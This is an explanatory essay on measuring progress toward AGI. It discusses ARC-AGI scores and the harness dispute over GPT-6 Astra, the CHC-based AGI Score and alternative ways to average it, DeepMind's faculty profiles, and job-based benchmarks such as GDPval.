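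Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 points out of 15, or about 47%.

Most people would also score below 100% under this rule, because they fail some levels and are slower than the median on others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

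The rule penalizes only actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, a system can reason indefinitely between moves without losing points. The score also doesn't reflect how much the system already knew about games. In terms of Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures a form of E and relies on the novelty of the games to keep P low.

### The record

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains further on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did much better, at a cost of about $4,500 per task.

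The launch scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from eWeek, and those for late 2025 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The latest scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and ARC Prize's analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both from September 2026.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per task or game | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | Vahdati and colleagues |
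| 1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 | Vahdati and colleagues |
| 1 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | – | OpenAI |
| 2 | March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 | eWeek |
| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 | Chollet and colleagues |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with an added harness | 54% | $31 | Chollet and colleagues |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | Vahdati and colleagues |
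| 2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – | OpenAI |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | OpenAI |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | about $475 | ARC Prize |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% | about $342 | ARC Prize |

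Each ARC-AGI-3 cost is the price of the whole run divided by its 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Competition entries such as NVARC's ran under tight limits on computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

### Did the models learn, or had they practised?

Practice may explain much of the high scores on the first two versions. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours in the prompt. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

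A developer can prepare a model for the private tasks without seeing them. It can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. With enough invented puzzles, a private task will usually resemble one the model has practised, much as in Chollet's lookup table. In the formula, such practice raises P and lowers GD, so training that raises a benchmark score can lower the intelligence the score is supposed to reflect.

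Computing power has become another way to increase skill. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), while the Deep Think version used 138,000. The company Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise its solutions, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Chollet's formula doesn't penalize the use of computation, though in 2019 he listed this as a possible addition. ARC Prize plots cost alongside score on its leaderboard so that readers can weigh the two themselves.

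CompressARC is at the other extreme. It is a tiny network with 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and no training before the test. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. On those tasks, it might well beat a frontier model by Chollet's formula because it starts with so little prior knowledge, but it gets no credit for the other 80%. Ranking systems by efficiency could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by score.

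ARC Prize designed the third version with these problems in mind. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so Astra's result on them is better evidence of learning than a similar score on ARC-AGI-2 would be. However, ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks whenever it tests a model through a company's servers.

### One model, two scores

The dispute over Astra's score began before Astra was released. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of simple games. It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

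OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Its new score was 62 points below the 100% that ARC Prize quotes for humans and 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

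ARC Prize used a plain harness because it held that a future AGI should not need strategies supplied by people. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games and then tried these harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The strategies that people had built into the harness did not carry over.

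ARC Prize tested Astra both ways when it came out, at several levels of reasoning effort. The "Provider Adapter" is the harness with OpenAI's settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance.

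OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. OpenAI said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real-world use and did not target the benchmark. But its table listed that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which both came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

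ARC Prize accepted both scores as state of the art and agreed that Astra had surpassed its human baseline for efficiency. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation said it had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. It still wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It now reports results from both harnesses.

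Both the model and the harness contributed to the result. Replacing Sol with Astra on the standard harness added 55 points, and replacing the harness around Astra added another 37. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so these settings do not make an ordinary model good at ARC-AGI-3.

The kind of help matters more than the amount. Duke's harness supplied ideas about how to play, which are priors in Chollet's sense and ought to count against the system. The Provider Adapter let the model remember its own thoughts, as every human tester could, but supplied no knowledge of the games. The 99.9% figure is therefore fairer for comparing how efficiently Astra and people learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and it also shows how well Astra does when it must decide for itself what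 to write down.

A third setup let Astra write and run code, and it built map readers, route planners and prediction checkers for individual games. ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of a model with tools, because its human testers had neither a scratch pad nor a computer they could program.

Companies released newer models that autumn. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports on Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. By early December, OpenAI had followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. A newer model could gain almost nothing with the Provider Adapter, but it could still gain up to 37 points with the standard harness.

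### When nobody can write a harder test

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An AI falls short of this definition if there is even one task that people learn easily and it does not. The foundation keeps looking for such tasks. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, TBPN Digest (2026) summarised the approach by saying that the field can declare AGI when ARC can find no more gaps to test.

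This stopping rule does not give a distance. Researchers can use it to decide when to stop saying "not yet", but two systems that both fail it may be very different distances from AGI. The scores on each version don't give a distance either, because the scale restarts with each new version. The foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". In early 2026 the best systems scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1, 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so an observer could have called AI nearly finished or barely started, depending on the version.

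AI systems took about six years to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1, no more than 18 months on ARC-AGI-2 and, if one accepts the Provider Adapter, just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. The tasks that AI fails also take people longer than before, rising from 30 seconds to five minutes and then to a median of eight minutes for a completed game. Simple puzzles that people solve at a glance and frontier models can't solve are evidently harder to find than they were. But these trends also reflect how much companies spent on the problem and how inventive the designers were, so they don't show how fast AI is approaching AGI.

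The rule could also give the wrong answer. People who follow it might declare AGI too early if designers only use tasks that a volunteer can finish in a 90-minute session. Learning a trade over two years is easy for many people in the relevant sense, but no ARC version includes anything like it. Aguilera Briones raises a related worry, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. People who follow the rule might also never declare AGI, because a system could outperform people at nearly every kind of learning and still fail at some odd task that a determined designer had found. Under a strict reading of the definition, such a system would not be AGI, but few people would consider it far from AGI.

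When ARC Prize launched the third version, it had already started on a fourth and planned a fifth. After Astra, it said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Both would depart from puzzles that are easy for ordinary people.

### Learning with too little knowledge and too little time

Chollet's formula starts the system afresh for each task, which he described as a simplification. It also sets no limit on computation, because he thought it was more useful at the time to measure how efficiently a system uses information. In the AI researcher Pei Wang's view, these choices leave out what defines intelligence, which is the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited capacity. New problems can arrive at any moment and must be solved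 in limited time, and some will be of a kind that nobody prepared it for.

By this definition, a program that follows a fixed procedure to a guaranteed answer is not intelligent, however difficult the problem. Neither is a network that stops learning after training. Much of mainstream AI would then not be on the path to AGI, and higher benchmark scores would not bring AGI any closer.

ARC-AGI-3 only partly meets Wang's conditions. The games are unfamiliar, and the model must choose what to remember because it can only keep a limited amount of text in view. But the game doesn't advance while the model thinks, so the model is under no time pressure.

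Wang set out his case in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of replies the next year. The computer scientist Peter Stone titled his reply *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*. A broader definition avoids the odd result of excluding most of what AI researchers build from their own field. But it doesn't settle how far away AGI is, because Deep Blue can belong to the history of AI without having been a step towards AGI.

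Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin argued in their reply for the potential of deep reinforcement learning. A network adapts during this training, often starting with almost no knowledge of its environment. Whether it satisfies Wang's definition depends on whether training counts as part of the system's operation or part of its construction. If training is construction, only what the system learns after its release counts. Researchers study this kind of learning as continual learning, and one could test it by having a model play fifty ARC games in a row and checking whether it needs fewer actions to learn the fifty-first.

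## How far is AI if intelligence is a profile of human abilities?

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities. It got full marks for mathematics and no points for learning from experience after release. The list of abilities came from psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century studying how people's scores on different mental tests relate.

### Where the list of abilities came from

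In an invented example, a thousand people take four tests, on vocabulary, history, mentally rotating shapes and jigsaw puzzles. The vocabulary and history scores have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 means that they rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The rotation and jigsaw scores also correlate at 0.7, but each correlates at only 0.3 with the vocabulary and history scores. A researcher could explain this pattern with two underlying abilities, one for knowledge and one for handling shapes, each of which affects two of the tests. Since 0.3 is still well above zero, she would probably add a general ability that affects all four.

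A statistical method called factor analysis does this for dozens of tests at once. Psychologists have applied it to many collections of tests, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed come next, followed by dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which word went with which picture. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

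From the late 1990s, publishers revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests to follow CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Kevin McGrew, whose papers on the theory they cite, is one of their 33 authors. They refer readers to the theory's critics but do not address the criticisms. The correlations behind the theory all come from people, so they do not establish whether the same tests are valid for machines.

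### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains and gave each 10% of a total they call the AGI Score. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

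| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function of two variables | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Decide whether two short sequences of tones are the same | 2% | 4% |
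| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number heard two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse before time runs out | 3% | 3% |
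| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points reflect new abilities to process images and sound. Ten came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment, and two from working memory for images and for combinations of sight and sound. The largest gain in a single domain was in reasoning, where GPT-5 passed the items on deduction, planning and understanding what people know.

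Each domain consists of smaller items, many of which have a pass mark, so a large improvement can leave a model's total score unchanged and a slight one can raise it by several points. For example, a model gets four points for avoiding invented facts if, without searching the internet, it gives wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. GPT-5 got none of these points. A model that cut its rate of wrong answers from 50% to 6% would still get none, but it would get all four once the rate fell below 5%.

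The human standard also varies from item to item. A model has to match the average well-educated adult on the speed items, but it has to reach the 90th percentile of the human population for full marks on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles in the table. Full marks in mathematics require competition geometry and multivariable calculus. One memory item requires remembering at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of other experiences.

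Few graduates could do all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. A well-educated adult would probably score below 100%, so GPT-5 was probably less than 43 points behind such a person, though nobody knows how much less. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

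Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind the AGI Score and give examples, but graders use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes the score harder for a developer to train for, and it should outlast any single benchmark. The researchers accept that two graders could give the same model different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and assume a particular culture, and that the knowledge items cover only some subjects.

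### Why memory storage scored zero

Of the ten points for long-term memory storage, four are for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one task, the model is introduced to several fictional people and must identify the botanist two days later. In another, it learns a made-up cipher by name and must later use it to encrypt a message.

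In all of these tasks, the tester must give the model the information in one session, ask for it in a new one, and switch off external tools such as internet search. A language model normally can no longer access the information in the new session. Its parameters, which store what it learned in training, do not change while people use it, and its context window, the text it can use during a conversation, does not carry over. GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore both scored zero, although GPT-5 had full marks for working memory for text. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of "amnesia", because the model has to learn the same background again in every session.

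Developers work around models' limited long-term memory with what the researchers call "capability contortions". One is to put everything the model might need, such as all the code for a program, into a very long context window. This is expensive, it can overload the model's attention, and in their view it fails for tasks that build up weeks of background. Another is to have the model look up facts in a database. This helps with facts it can't reliably recall from training, but it is a poor substitute for the memory of a long working relationship. The researchers instead have in mind something like an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

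If a product saves notes about its users, a grader could treat the notes as an external tool, switch them off and give the product a zero. The same product could score well under Burnell and colleagues' approach, which evaluates the whole system.

### How old the scores are

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published AGI Score for any model released in 2026. The 57% score is therefore out of date and does not measure how far current systems are from AGI.

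Some of the points GPT-5 missed would probably be easy for newer models. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means using feedback to work out an unstated sorting rule and dropping that rule when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this item to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. A model that can do this would probably pass a card-sorting test.

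GPT-5 lacked 43 points, of which only three were in reasoning. Another 22 were in the three memory domains, ten in vision and hearing, and seven in speed. High scores on ARC puzzles therefore help little in estimating how many of the 43 points a 2026 model would gain.

### Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. But they calculate the AGI Score by adding up points, so a point gained in general knowledge can offset one lost in memory. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

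The geometric mean is an alternative that penalizes uneven scores. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If there were two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean would be 50%, while the geometric mean would be the square root of 90 × 10, or 30%.

For GPT-5, with each domain marked out of ten, the product is

9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 0

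The geometric mean is therefore 0%, whatever the other nine scores are. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, the product of the ten scores would have been 7,257,600 and its tenth root 4.85, or about 49%. The arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 58%. A second point would have raised the geometric mean only to 52%.

Which mean is better depends on how tasks combine the abilities. Proofreading an article mostly takes one ability, and over many jobs of that kind the arithmetic mean is a fair guide to what a system can do. An assistant who runs a long project has to read, reason and remember, and will fail if any one of these is missing. The geometric mean suits the second case, but it is a poor measure of progress because a zero in any domain makes the whole score 0%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%, although GPT-4 scores zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one.

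### A measure between the two means

The AI researcher Fares Fourati proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family of generalized means, which depend on a number p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. For the two abilities at 90% and 10%, the harmonic mean is 18%. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10%.

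Fourati thinks no single value of p is right. With p at 1, high scores in other domains can offset a complete failure in one, while at very low values only the weakest domain counts. He therefore calculates M(p) for every value from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. A system that is equally good at everything has a flat curve, so this average equals its ordinary mean. An uneven system has a curve that drops steeply as p falls.

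The formula breaks down when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, a millionth of full marks. This is why he gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. (He also gives its AGI Score as 58%, a point higher than the published table, which makes little difference.)

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
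| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was 76 points from AGI instead of 43. The larger gap comes mostly from its memory storage score. The results below come from applying the same formula to GPT-5's published profile with a few points added to that score.

| Points for memory storage | AGI Score | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
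|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | about 48% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | about 54% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% | about 61% |

One point out of ten for memory, perhaps for remembering a list of words, would double the coherence measure. Fourati ran a similar exercise for an imaginary "GPT-6" with three points for memory, and took the result as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can bring large gains in coherence. But nearly all of the rise in the table comes from the first point, which suggests that the measure mainly reflects whether any domain is at zero. The result also depends on the tiny number used in place of zero. GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31% if that number were a thousandth of full marks, and about 8% if it were a billionth.

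Fourati offers some support for GPT-5's 24% from other tests. The score was close to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, where different versions scored about 10% and 18%, and GPT-4's 7% was close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. But there is no reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to match an average over ten abilities. The resemblance may not have lasted, because GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that scores zero on memory storage can't reach even 40% on the coherence measure, however good it is at everything else.

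That ceiling is also a problem when the score is applied to people. An adult blind from birth would score zero for visual processing and therefore below 40% overall, even with full marks in the other nine domains. Nobody would conclude that such a person lacked general intelligence. The strict approach looks right for memory, since so many other abilities depend on it, but wrong for sight, since people manage without it. A good rule would have to distinguish the abilities that general intelligence requires from those that merely tend to accompany it, and neither mean does that.

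The problem gets worse within domains. When Fourati combined the items in each domain by a geometric mean, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to nearly zero, because the model transcribed speech well but failed the items on rhythm, music and the sounds of words. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But the same calculation would give a person with normal hearing and no ear for music a hearing score near zero.

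He recommends reporting the arithmetic mean for breadth and a stricter figure for balance, rather than replacing the other numbers with his own. He has also tried the method on 17 other benchmarks with later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those benchmarks don't cover the ten domains, so the results are not updated AGI Scores.

### Are equal weights fair?

In people, scores on tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict scores on other mental tests, so a psychologist might give reasoning more weight than, say, hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all the abilities equally, because the same correlation need not hold in AI systems. A model can be excellent at pattern puzzles and still have no lasting memory. They describe this choice as agnosticism about which abilities matter most in a machine.

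Equal weights can also be defended on practical grounds, because they are simple and public, and the researchers could not have adjusted them to favour a particular model. Anyone who proposes different weights has to give a reason for each.

The weakness of this defence is that equal weights depend on how abilities are divided into domains. The AGI Score has three domains for memory and three for things mostly learned at school (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics). Merging the three memory domains into one, and weighting the resulting eight domains equally, would raise GPT-5's score to 65%. Merging the three school domains instead would lower it to 47%. CHC theory itself divides abilities a little differently. According to the researchers' notes, general knowledge corresponds to two of its broad abilities and speed to three. Weighting all 13 abilities equally would give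 GPT-5 a score of 55%.

So GPT-5's distance to AGI was between 35 and 53 points under these divisions, all of which seem reasonable. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 varied less. It was 30 points with the original domains, 36 with memory merged and 28 with the school domains merged. An AGI Score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how far they are from AGI.

### Ten results and no total

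Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by giving a system ten separate results and not combining them. Google DeepMind published their framework in March 2026. It draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking, whereas CHC theory relies mainly on correlations between test scores.

Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- perception
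- generation, which covers producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Mathematics and general knowledge, two of GPT-5's best subjects, would count for less here because neither is a faculty of its own. Attention and metacognition are faculties, although the AGI Score has no domain for either. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately across all the faculties.

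They also separate learning from memory. A system fails at learning if it can recall what it already knows but can't update it, and at memory if it takes in new information but later loses it. The AGI Score counts both failures under memory storage, so a developer can't tell from a zero there which one to fix.

Both frameworks are modeled on human cognition, but they differ on what it includes. Hendrycks and colleagues award up to three points for generating images and short videos, though they concede that people often need tools to turn a complicated mental picture into an image. Burnell and colleagues count native image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and people lack.

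Their evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. The testers should keep the tasks private and have an outside party check the tasks and the results. Tasks should range from easy to challenging for people. Their format should also vary, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons that have little to do with the faculty.

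In the second stage, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues wanted a broad sample, but they limited it to these adults because they also wanted to predict how systems would do in real situations, which require knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and through schooling.

In the third stage, the testers produce the profile by combining the task results for each faculty into a score and converting it to a percentile of the human sample. They could average the tasks or use a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each item, but either way they should report how uncertain each result is. Percentiles are also useful because they cap scores at the top of the human range, so a model that knows a thousand times more facts than anyone in the sample gets no extra credit for it.

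According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything on the list, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

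Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. They are related, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet it, assuming that scores are normally distributed. By the first description, then, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses. A system just above the median on every faculty would have more even abilities than nearly all people, but with correlations of 0.5, about ten people in eleven would still outperform it on at least one faculty.

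### Profiles without systems

The framework does not yet give a distance for any real AI system. Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, because many of the tests needed to profile real ones did not exist when they wrote. They found good benchmarks for some areas, including problem solving and perception, but large gaps in others. Many of the best benchmarks were also fully public, so their contents could have ended up in training data.

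To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind announced a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. According to the announcement, by Burnell and a colleague, entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026 to design tests for the five abilities where good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They could try their tests on a selection of leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries for each ability and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. The results were due on June 1.

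Better tests would still not show how much each faculty matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with little social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. They write that researchers have not yet shown such links, and that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the work it will do.

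## How far is AI if AGI is defined by the work it can do?

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a machine can do rather than on its mental abilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test", which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people are paid to do. *What is AGI?*, a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts this as a provisional definition. It suggests listing the economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

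Nilsson required only the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone used it. One reason was that he expected many of today's jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making had.

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that definitions like this leave open whether AGI must beat the best human at the task, an average one or one picked at random. "Most" is just as vague, because it could refer to the number of jobs or to their economic value. If a system can do 60 of the 100 jobs in a small economy, but those 60 earn only 30% of the wages, it meets the first standard and not the second.

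Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Leaked documents revealed a cruder threshold in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, under which ChatGPT had to generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare AGI. A popular product could eventually earn that much without becoming more capable.

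### Levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) liked the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works inside. But they thought that economic value might miss parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that the definition seemed to require deployment. They would give a system credit for a job it could do even if the law reserved that job for people. They also excluded physical tasks, which the charter does not mention. They took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company had not meant to include such tasks.

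Their own proposal, from Google DeepMind, is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowd work by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
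| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" matched most earlier definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI". A system could therefore meet most of those definitions and still be two levels below OpenAI's.

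The grid doesn't include a test for placing systems in it. Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and wrote that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which Burnell and colleagues later set out to provide. The levels are also coarse. A system that matched the median professional on 5% of tasks and one that did so on 45% would both be at level 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid classes systems only as "narrow" or "general". They proposed five degrees of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

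### GDPval: a day's work, graded by professionals

OpenAI has built a test that comes close to its charter's definition of AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the sectors' highest-earning occupations, by total wages, that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet and international health standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

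Another professional from the same occupation compares the expert's work with the model's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model as good as the experts would win about as often as it lost. When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives GPT-5.2 Pro's result in February 2026 as 60% wins and 14% ties. It lost the other 26%, so by this measure AI had already overtaken the experts.

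The time saved is less impressive. GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But checking its work took an expert 109 minutes, and GPT-5 beat the human version only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes all the other tasks, the average comes to

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

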